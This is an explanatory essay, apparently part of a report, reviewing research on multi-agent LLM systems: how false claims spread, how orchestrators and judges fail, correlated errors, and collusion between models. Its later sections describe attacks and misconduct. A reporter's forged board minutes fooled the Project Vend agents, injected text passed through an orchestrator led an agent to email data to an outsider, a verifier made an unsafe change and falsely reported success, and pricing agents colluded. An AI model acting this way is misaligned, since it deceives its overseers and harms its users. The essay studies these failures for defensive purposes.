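Suppose the shop orchestrator's instructions include a false note that the payment logs have moved to a new database. Every planner and worker would probably use the wrong logs. If only one worker had the note, the error would usually stop with that worker.

Xie and colleagues credit the central agent with blocking the worker's claim, but part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Each team had four agents, so one affected agent is 25% of the team. If the figures are average shares of the team, then in many runs even the worker with the false note didn't use it, perhaps because the central agent never gave that worker a task where the note mattered.

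Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, also found an advantage for hierarchical teams, which lost the least performance when some agents were made to produce errors. The size of this advantage should depend on which agent is faulty, since in the LangGraph and CrewAI teams a claim from the central agent spread six to ten times as far as one from a worker.

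Teams without a centre did not contain the false claim either. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks in which agents work in a chain, each building on earlier agents' output, and the claim reached 89.2% of agents in one and all of them in the other. It also reached every agent in two frameworks where the whole team reads a shared conversation. Some of these teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer did not reliably stop the claim. However, the researchers planted the claim in the first agent of each chain, which is the worst place for it because all the other agents come later.

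### How a false claim spreads

Xie and colleagues model the spread like an infection. In each round, an agent that has not yet adopted the claim does so with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

where *m* is the number of affected agents it hears from, and β is the probability that a message from any one of them is enough. An affected agent drops the claim with probability δ, for example because it notices a contradiction.

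The researchers estimated β at 0.42 for LangGraph and 0.26 for AutoGen, where agents share a conversation. A LangGraph worker receives messages only from the central agent. If that agent keeps repeating the claim, the worker has a 42% chance of adopting it in the first round and about an 80% chance within three. A single message is less likely to spread the claim in AutoGen, but an agent that receives it from three others has about a 59% chance of adopting it in one round.

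The claim tends to spread at first if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the table that records which agents read each other's messages, which measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. For a centre with three workers, ρ is √3, or about 1.73, and for four agents that all read each other, it is 3. For LangGraph, βρ is about 0.73, far above the estimated δ of 0.08. The claim would die out by itself only if agents were about nine times harder to persuade.

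In a chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts no growth. The claim still reached nearly every agent, because each one passed it to the next. The condition therefore shows whether a claim builds up through repeated exchange, but not how far it can spread. Xie and colleagues describe it as a heuristic rather than a calibrated measure of risk. The model also uses the same β for every agent, so it leaves out the most useful property an arbiter could have, which is being harder to persuade than the components around it.

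### Taking false claims out of messages

The same researchers built a software layer between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends the message back for correction if any claim contradicts them. It can also look up claims that it can neither confirm nor contradict. The researchers tested it with both undisguised false claims and false claims disguised as company policy or security advice.

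| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| New layer, no look-ups | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| New layer, look-ups for central roles only | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| New layer, look-ups for every agent | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Guard that replaces whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

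Checking uncertain claims only from central roles, such as the agents that summarise or decide, worked nearly as well as checking those from every agent and used about half as many tokens. A developer who can't check everything should therefore probably check what the arbiter sends out.

The guard in the last row kept the false claim out of most results, but it refused so much that few of those results were usable. In the shop, such a guard might discard a planner's whole report, including the retry plan, because of one false sentence. Xie and colleagues adapted this guard from another project for comparison, so a version designed for these teams might do better.

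Detecting false claims did little on its own. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the power to block or send back a message, 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without any defence. Similarly, a critic's warning about a proposal may have little effect if the arbiter can ignore it.

Correcting the claim later also left more work to undo. On average, agents had done one round of affected work before a correction at step 2 and 3.9 rounds before a correction at step 6. But this measure counts what agents produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

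### Five designs on the same budget

Following one planted claim doesn't show whether a central agent improves the final result. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured this by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** agents work alone, and another component joins their outputs together.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs the agents over several rounds.
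- **Decentralised:** agents debate each other's work and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange messages with each other.

The study tested these five designs on six sets of tasks with up to nine models, for a total of 260 combinations. Every design had the same tools, task prompts and total budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for two of the team designs.

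| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The 80.8% gain in financial analysis is relative, a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. These tasks divide naturally, so one agent could read the news about a merger while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The Minecraft tasks do not divide naturally. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. With three agents, the orchestrator gave the recipe to one and had another check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

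In the shop, one agent can read the payment logs while another reads the payment code, but installing the retry rule is a sequence of steps that a second agent would mostly hinder.

The centralised design did better than the independent one on five of the six tasks. But averaged over all the combinations, it succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for the single agent and 47.7% for the decentralised design. One reason may be that coordination takes extra turns. The centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average and the single agent 7.2, so with the same token budget, the teams had about 170 tokens per turn and the single agent about 670.

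Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This result held up best in Kim and colleagues' statistical checks. A formula based on such patterns correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations left out of the analysis. It was much worse at predicting success rates, particularly on unfamiliar types of tasks.

### What "error amplification" means

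The paper's most quoted figures are for error amplification relative to a single agent, which is set at 1. Kim and colleagues report 4.4 for the centralised design, 5.1 for the hybrid, 7.8 for the decentralised and 17.2 for the independent. The last figure can't mean that independent agents got 17 times as many tasks wrong, because the single agent already failed more than half of them.

The figures come from a trace-level measure, which uses the tokens in each trace to estimate how much extra work coordination failures create. The paper also defines a task-level measure, which is simply the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

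(1 − *P*ₜₑₐₘ) / (1 − *P*ₛᵢₙ₉ₗₑ)

where each *P* is a success rate. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply 0.630/0.534, or about 1.18, for the independent design and 0.537/0.534, or about 1.01, for the centralised one. Having an orchestrator thus avoided a rise of roughly a fifth in failures, which is useful but far less dramatic than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4.

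The trace-level measure is also hard to interpret. Amplification is by far the highest for the independent agents, even though they exchange no messages and have no coordination failures in the paper's breakdown of errors. When the analysis controlled for other features of each design, amplification by itself did not predict success (*p* = 0.658), although it was associated with worse results on tasks that a single agent already handled well.

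The figures also do not compare an arbiter with a panel. The component that joined the independent agents' outputs did not compare them or count votes, so a wrong answer went into the result alongside the right ones.

The breakdown of errors is better evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. Agents left out something they had already established in 8.3% of cases under the centralised design and 24.1% under the independent one. They contradicted themselves logically in 9.1% of cases under the centralised design and 16.8% under the independent one. But debate between equals achieved much of the same benefit, with rates of 11.2% for omissions and 11.5% for contradictions, so the improvement seems to come mainly from having the work checked, whether or not the checker is at the centre.

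### Why the orchestrator gets most of the blame

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, asked which component was responsible when a team failed. They built four systems, for research reports, coding, web browsing and answering questions from documents, each with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and two to four workers. They labelled the failures by hand, attributing errors in planning or in choosing a worker to the orchestrator and errors in using tools to the workers. The orchestrator was responsible for 67.7% of failures on average, and for most of them in every system.

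This looks like strong support for the view that the centre is the weak point. If blame fell equally on every component, the orchestrator's share would be between 20% and 33%. But an orchestrator makes many more decisions than any one worker. Suppose it makes *k* decisions for every action by a worker, and each decision or action is equally likely to ruin the run. If such errors are rare, the orchestrator's share of the failures is

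*k* / (*k* + 1)

If the orchestrator makes two decisions per action, such as which worker to use and what to tell it, its share of the failures is 67%. Magentic-One's Orchestrator answers five questions before each action, which would make its share 83%. An orchestrator could therefore be as reliable per decision as its workers and still account for two thirds of the failures.

A component with more duties is likely to cause more failures, and removing it wouldn't remove the duties. If the shop replaced its orchestrator with a group of equals, someone would still have to decide who reads the logs, and could still decide badly. The count is also weak evidence about an arbiter that only chooses, because the proposers would then make most of the planning errors.

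Workers' mistakes probably cause some of the orchestrator's failures. Zhu and colleagues observed that the orchestrator could detect a worker's mistake and rearrange the task, but doing so put more pressure on the orchestrator. It often lost track of the task and then repeated steps or stopped too soon, which the annotators would count as the orchestrator's own failure.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers measured how uncertain orchestrators were about which worker to use next, and fitted a curve to how this changed during a run. The size of the early swings in uncertainty fell from 3.16 to 0.49 when they replaced the workers' outputs with correct information, and rose to 9.85 when they inserted errors. These numbers are parameters of the fitted curve, not direct measurements, so only the direction of the changes means much, but the workers' reports clearly affected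 how certain the orchestrators were about what to do next.

Swapping components is a better way to find the weak one than assigning blame. Kim and colleagues did this on the web research tasks by combining stronger and weaker models from the same company. For all three companies, centralised teams did better with the stronger model as the workers than as the orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%.

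Cursor made the opposite choice in its July 2026 swarm, using the strongest models as planners and cheaper ones as workers. Both choices could be right. In web research, a worker that misses the crucial page leaves the orchestrator with nothing to combine, while in Cursor's swarm a planner's design mistake can affect thousands of lines of code. The weak point depends on which role requires the hardest judgement, and that is not always the central one.

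### Longer reasoning can hurt an orchestrator

Zhu and colleagues found that giving the central role to a model that reasons at length before it acts often made results worse. They tested many models as the orchestrator of seven workers on 679 generated tasks with checkpoints along the way. Moving GPT-5 from its high reasoning setting to its low one cut token use by about 69% and raised the share of steps it got right from 25.1% to 30.2%. Qwen3-Max also did better with its reasoning switched off, at 41.3%.

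Their explanation is that an orchestrator has to read the user's request, its own instructions and long reports from several workers. If it also generates thousands of tokens of its own reasoning, it has less attention left for these and may overlook a rule in its instructions. In the shop, an orchestrator might reason for so long about how to install the retries that it misses a worker's remark that the shop doesn't store card numbers.

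This may not be a general rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, completed 44.1% of tasks, the most of any model. GPT-5 completed only 11.7%, compared with 29.6% for the older GPT-4.1, which suggests that the benchmark or its prompts may have suited some models badly. All the models received the same prompts, and a fixed checkpoint can penalise a model that reaches the goal by another route.

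The result also may not apply to an arbiter. An orchestrator reads a growing record and decides again at every step, while an arbiter can read three proposals once. Models that reason before answering generally showed less position bias when comparing pairs of texts, so longer reasoning may help an arbiter choose even if it makes an orchestrator worse at directing.

### Missing and mistaken checks

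Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures by type instead of by component. Six experts studied 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and the team used these to develop MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. They then used OpenAI's o1 model to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its labels agreed well with the experts' (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The low figure for withheld information that Meiklejohn cites comes from the same data.

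The 14 failure modes fall into three groups. Problems with the system's design account for about 44% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32%, and problems with verification for 24%. The most common mode is repeating a step that is already complete, at 15.7%. Missing or incomplete verification accounts for 8.2% of failures and incorrect verification for 9.1%, a total of 17.3%. The rest of the verification group consists of runs that ended too early.

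This share probably understates what better checking could achieve. A program that ignores the user's instructions counts as a design failure, but it also got past whatever check the system had. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, even when their prompts asked for more. One system, ChatDev, produced a chess program and approved it without testing it against the rules of chess.

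ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. In some runs, the chief product officer ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. The researchers made two repairs, using the same GPT-4o model throughout:

- Clarifying the roles, so that the chief executive had the final say, raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points.
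- Adding a check of whether the program met the user's overall objective raised it by 15.6 points.

Both repairs concern the arbiter's job. The first settles who decides, and the second changes what the system checks before it accepts a result. In the shop, the second repair would mean checking whether the owner would be happy with a plan's outcome, not just whether the plan would run. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the first repair produced about three more working programs and the second about five, and success rates remained low. That difference is too small to show that a better check helps more than settling who decides.

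### Where the errors start

Together, these studies support having a central component check other agents' work, provided that something also checks the central component. They don't show that a central component makes a team more reliable overall, because that depends on how many of the errors start in that component.

If a share *h* of false claims starts in the centre and reaches every agent, and the rest start in a worker and reach 9.7% of the team, as they did in LangGraph, then the average claim reaches *h* + 0.097(1 − *h*) of the team. If claims are equally likely to start in any of the four agents, *h* is 0.25 and the average claim reaches about 32% of the team. The average would be 62.5% in a chain of four where every agent believes the one before, and close to 100% in a shared conversation.

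The centre loses much of this advantage if it is the main source of errors. If *h* were 0.677, the orchestrator's share of failures in the four systems that Zhu and colleagues built, the average claim would reach about 71% of the team, which is worse than the chain. This is only an illustration, because a share of failures is not a share of false claims. But it suggests a reason to separate the roles, since an arbiter that only chooses has fewer opportunities to introduce an error than an orchestrator that also plans, assigns and summarises.

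None of the five studies tested this directly, because their central agents generally planned or assigned work as well as making choices. The repair that gave ChatDev's chief executive the final say comes closest.

Most of the evidence also comes from outdated models. The taxonomy relies on the GPT-4 series, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older open models, and the 67.7% figure comes from GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues first published their experiments in 2024. Xie and colleagues don't name the model behind their agents, but their checking layer used GPT-4o-mini. The newest models in the comparisons by Kim and colleagues and in the reasoning experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

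Newer models probably repeat fewer steps and use tools better, so the mix of failures has likely changed. It is less clear that they would resist a false claim from the orchestrator. The planted notice was part of an agent's standing instructions, which a well-trained model is supposed to follow, and a worker that hears only from the orchestrator has no other account to check the claim against.

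## Does the arbiter share the proposers' mistakes?

An arbiter that runs on the same model as the planners may miss their mistakes even when it reads every proposal in full. If a planner overlooks a step because its model handles payment systems poorly, the arbiter may rate the plan unusually highly because it would have written much the same one.

### A shopkeeper and its chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes such a case. In the first phase, a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, where it lost money and gave discounts indiscriminately. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added another Claude agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it. Cash also told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval,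 which made Claudius the proposer and Cash the arbiter.

Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the requests. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so some of the old generosity continued in another form. A refund or credit costs the shop the whole sale, while a discount costs only part of it. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Cash.

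The two agents also failed together in other ways. They sometimes chatted all night, drifting into messages about "eternal transcendence". When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign. A staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic says Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. It also suspects that training models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If that training made Claudius too eager to please customers, it would also have made Cash too eager to approve Claudius's requests.

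Other changes worked better. Anthropic gave Claudius a procedure for new products that required it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer. Prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise and often made a profit, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division between its job and Claudius's. This divided the work between the agents but didn't separate proposing from choosing. Firmer prompts eventually reduced the unwise discounts and the overnight conversations.

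Project Vend had no control group. Anthropic upgraded the model, added tools and rewrote instructions over the same period, and the staff grew tired of haggling. Nobody ran the shop with another company's model as chief executive, so the shared-model explanation is plausible but untested. The ratio of eight approvals to one refusal is also hard to judge without knowing how many requests deserved a refusal. Still, this one case shows that an agent with its own title and targets, and the power to refuse, can approve much of what it was meant to stop.

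### The boardroom coup

The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried the system in late 2025. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, describes the trial in an article also published by To Vima. Journalists first persuaded the older version of Claudius, which worked alone, to give away nearly all its stock. The newer version, with Cash in charge, arrived after a week, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices.

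Then Katherine Long, a reporter, gave Claudius a document that supposedly proved the business was a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring fun to the newsroom. She added forged minutes showing that a board had suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed this on to Cash. Cash discussed it with Claudius and accepted it, and everything became free again.

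Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up. Anthropic also said the model had fewer guardrails than the public version. Neither explanation requires a shared blind spot, but the second agent, Cash, clearly added little protection, since both agents accepted the same forgery. Cash had also received the news from Claudius, the agent it was supposed to supervise, so the trial can't separate the effect of using one model from the effect of relying on one source.

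### How often models make the same mistakes

Using a different company's model as the arbiter helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking wrong answers at random would have given 33%. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

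In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Two models that are nearly always right must nearly always agree, so the similarity measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

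Models can share even more of their mistakes on a specialised subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the most relevant test for current arbiters, in which models picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time and had an error correlation of 0.20. The correlation between the errors of frontier and small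 models was 0.07.

These figures give a rough idea of what different arbiters would catch. When the proposer and the arbiter have different error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, Banu's formula for the probability that both are wrong becomes

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The table applies this formula to a proposer that picks one of two responses and an arbiter that agrees or disagrees.

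| Proposer and arbiter | Both wrong | Proposer's errors that the arbiter misses | Right choices that the arbiter opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small models | 16% | 47% | 27% |
| Two frontier models from different companies | 5% | 60% | 4% |
| Frontier proposer, small arbiter | 4% | 45% | 33% |

Two frontier models are wrong together less often than two small ones, so the system doesn't become less accurate as the models' errors grow more similar. But a frontier arbiter catches a smaller share of the errors that remain. A small arbiter catches more of them, mainly because it disagrees more often in general, and it would also oppose a third of the frontier model's correct choices.

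The link between capability and correlation was less consistent on a second set of comparisons, about safety. The three models from different companies again had a high correlation (0.60), but three Gemini models had a correlation of 0.32, close to the small models' 0.29.

### Favouring one's own family

An arbiter may also favour proposals from models like itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues show how this can happen without any preference for a familiar style. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models that share its errors. It also underrates models that are more accurate than it is, because it can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. In the shop, a weak arbiter would therefore tend to approve mistakes it would make itself and reject a strong planner's better ideas.

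In a study by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a simple difference in scores can mix bias with real differences in quality. One solution is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. When *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only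 about 8% of the bias, so removing the planners' names from proposals in the shop would probably do little to reduce it.

### Collusion is a different problem

Components can share an error without taking account of each other, but collusion requires them to act together against the system's purpose. The shop's arbiter makes an ordinary error if it misses step fourteen, but it colludes if it notices the step and approves it because it expects the planner to return the favour. Testing the arbiter on plans with known faults would reveal many shared errors, but a colluding arbiter might pass the test and still approve the planner's next harmful plan.

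Drexler's open agency depends on the proposers and critics not colluding. He argues that collusion is "fragile under conditions that are quite natural to implement", as Drexler puts it in an online discussion. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists the conditions:

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless every system joins |
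| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Communication | Any two systems can communicate | Information travels only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with limited visibility |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared by all | Not shared |

Drexler points out that developers have other reasons to create the disrupting conditions. Competing proposers produce better plans, varied critics find more faults, and a model that stays fixed and keeps no memory between problems gives more stable results. A single honest critic can also expose a deception. If each of ten critics would go along with a deception 80% of the time, all ten would do so only about 11% of the time if they acted independently, but 80% of the time if they were copies of one model that always behaved alike.

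The usual objection is that systems far more capable than people would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain. They might not even need to exchange messages, because each could predict how the others would reason. Drexler replies that dismissing a promising approach requires "something like a theorem", not general claims about smart entities. His own list of conditions isn't a theorem either, and it gives little assurance about a system with one planner and one arbiter, because they are few, interact repeatedly, and may be copies of the same model.

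Experiments on pricing provide some evidence. In these simulated markets, models set prices for competing sellers and can't talk to each other, but each earns more if all of them keep prices high. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used DeepSeek-R1 models and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both told to value long-term profit | 22% |
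| One told to value long-term profit, one short-term | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Different goals and different information weakened collusion among the sellers, as Drexler would predict. Adding more sellers eventually weakened it too, although three sellers raised prices more than two did. Using models of different sizes did not weaken it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

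Mixing companies' models has a less reliable effect. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four inexpensive models from different providers in markets with four sellers. Markets of only Claude models captured 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Markets of only GPT models captured none because their prices rose beyond the most profitable level. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones, and adding Gemini to a market made it more collusive. Only the market with one model from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market.

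So models can coordinate without communicating, and using models from different suppliers doesn't by itself prevent it. But the sellers had instructions to maximise profit, and high prices served that goal. An arbiter has no similar reason to approve a harmful plan unless its training or instructions give it one. These experiments also didn't test whether models would hide their cooperation from a supervisor.

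### What makes an arbiter independent

Several direct comparisons support using a different model as the arbiter. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. One model proposed solutions and another accepted or rejected them. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. Suppose 70% of solutions are right and the checker accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 87.5% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 5 points.

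Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most when a model from another family checked them. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the proposer's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training models to reason made them worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those of other families. Checking also helped more in mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the proposer.

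A different model can still be a worse arbiter if it is less capable. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models, without running the code, review solutions to 116 programming problems and rewrite them if necessary. The table shows how many of the final programs worked.

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
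| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 benefited more from Claude's review than from its own, but when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 that had worked and fixed only 3. Claude working alone did better than either mixed pair. An arbiter that can only accept or reject programs wouldn't break any, but it could reject a good one.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. This was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. In *Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) compared whole teams on science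 and mathematics problems. Teams scored 0.63 with five different models and 0.61 with one model in every role. The solvers, the critic and the component that combined their answers all changed at once, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of changing only the arbiter.

Giving the arbiter information the planner didn't have seems to do more than taking information away. In Song's study, reviewing work in a fresh session instead of the one that produced it raised a combined score for errors found and false alarms only from 27.1% to 28.6%, which could be chance. In Project Vend, looking up real prices was among the most useful changes, and the onion contract failed because someone outside the system knew the law. Neither Project Vend example is a controlled comparison, but in both, outside information corrected a mistake that two copies of the model had been ready to make.

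Giving the arbiter different instructions is the easiest change to make, but probably the least effective against shared errors. Cash's instructions as chief executive did not remove the blind spots it shared with Claudius. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with the same prompt style were no more correlated than judges with different styles. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave copies of one model different roles, such as reviewing code for security or for correctness. Over several rounds, their scores converged. The reviews reduced security flaws overall but made certain flaws more common, and mixing models didn't solve the problem.

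Instructions matter more when they change what an agent is trying to achieve. The long-term and short-term sellers differed only in their prompts, and that difference halved the price rise. Forbidding collusion is less dependable. Keppo and colleagues found that models responded to instructions to avoid it, but Lee cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion and a prohibition in the prompt didn't.

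A different reward for the arbiter would address the cause Anthropic suspects in Project Vend, that training had made both agents too eager to please. The nearest evidence is the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, where an opposing reward made a critic useful even though it ran on the same model as the proposer. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training as judges, which lowered their average error correlation only from 0.174 to 0.153, but they didn't give different judges opposing rewards. Nobody in these studies trained an arbiter on a different reward from its proposers and compared it with an ordinary copy. An arbiter rewarded for every refusal would reject the retries as readily as the plan to switch off the fraud check, so a developer could instead reward it for correct verdicts on a mixture of good and bad plans that the owner has already judged.

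## Can the arbiter be misled or bypassed, and who should hold the role?

An arbiter trained on the owner's past verdicts can still choose badly if someone has tampered with what it reads, and it can't help if the work starts without it.

### Outside text that passes for an instruction

A language model receives the owner's instructions and the contents of a log, email or web page as one stream of text. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of the stream and treat the rest only as information. Anyone who can write to a source that an agent reads may therefore be able to give the agent orders. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The shop is exposed because customers type their own names and delivery notes, and some of that text ends up in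 the payment logs.

Attackers can also exploit the way agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents and gave each one a defence that stops outside text from changing that agent's plan. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A line planted in the database had no effect on the agent that read it or on the orchestrator. But the orchestrator copied the summary, including the planted line, into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions and also emailed the data to an outsider.

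The shop's arbiter is in much the same position as that third agent. It may never open the payment logs, but it reads a proposal from a subagent that did.

### Trust in a name or a role

An arbiter can also go wrong by trusting a component because of its label. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* with 1,890 tasks. In each task, an orchestrator could change files only through four subagents, one of which had a risky goal while the other three served the user. In most tasks, the orchestrator saw a label for each subagent, such as its model's name or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family, and the label was sometimes false.

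When other evidence contradicted the risky subagent, the orchestrator still acted on the subagent's advice in an average of 72.0% of runs across 16 combinations of model and scaffold. The lowest rate was 48.0%, and the highest was 100%, with Kimi K2.6.

False family labels led the orchestrator to obtain the risky subagent's response more often, in 74.6% of tasks when the labels were reversed compared with 25.9% when they were true. They had a much smaller effect on execution, which the risky response governed in 25.3% of tasks with reversed labels and 18.1% with true ones. The labels may not explain all of this difference, because the models behind them also changed in the paper's paired examples.

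Two runs of the same task, both with GPT-5.6-Luna as the orchestrator, show how much the outcome can depend on one subagent's report. The user wanted a file made read-only, and a planted note contained an instruction to make an unsafe change to a different file. In the first run, the worker did what the user asked. The verifier then followed the planted note, made the unsafe change and reported that everything was in order. The orchestrator accepted this report without checking the other file.

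In the other run, which used a different scaffold, the orchestrator consulted all four subagents. One checked the file and contradicted the worker's claim to have finished. The orchestrator revised its conclusion, a third subagent made the change, and a fourth confirmed it. The orchestrator responded to the contradiction as an arbiter should, but this test was easier because no subagent followed the planted note and there was no harmful change for a verifier to hide.

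Mao and colleagues also tried three defences, using Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores, most of which measured how the orchestrator made its decisions. But the score for harm at the end of the run fell in only one scaffold and rose slightly in the other two. Proving that the labels were genuine worsened the harm score in all three scaffolds, presumably because advice with a genuine label can still be unsafe. Requiring a check before any action barely changed the harm score and, in one scaffold, raised the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

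Unchecked trust is common even when nobody is attacking. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, August 2026) analysed 147 traces of agents doing ordinary research and coding tasks, and found that in 78 of them (53.1%) the system had accepted a single subagent's result without checking it. This category is broader than it sounds, since the paper's example is an orchestrator that planned four searches, ran none of them and answered from memory. All 147 traces had a perfect security score under the dataset's own marking scheme, so a developer who relied on that score would have seen nothing wrong.

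The same researchers then attacked a pipeline of ten agents that included a reviewer, a critic and a final validator. Every type of attack succeeded more than 60% of the time with each of three models, and the pipeline recovered from at most 22% of the successful attacks.

### Work that starts before anything is chosen

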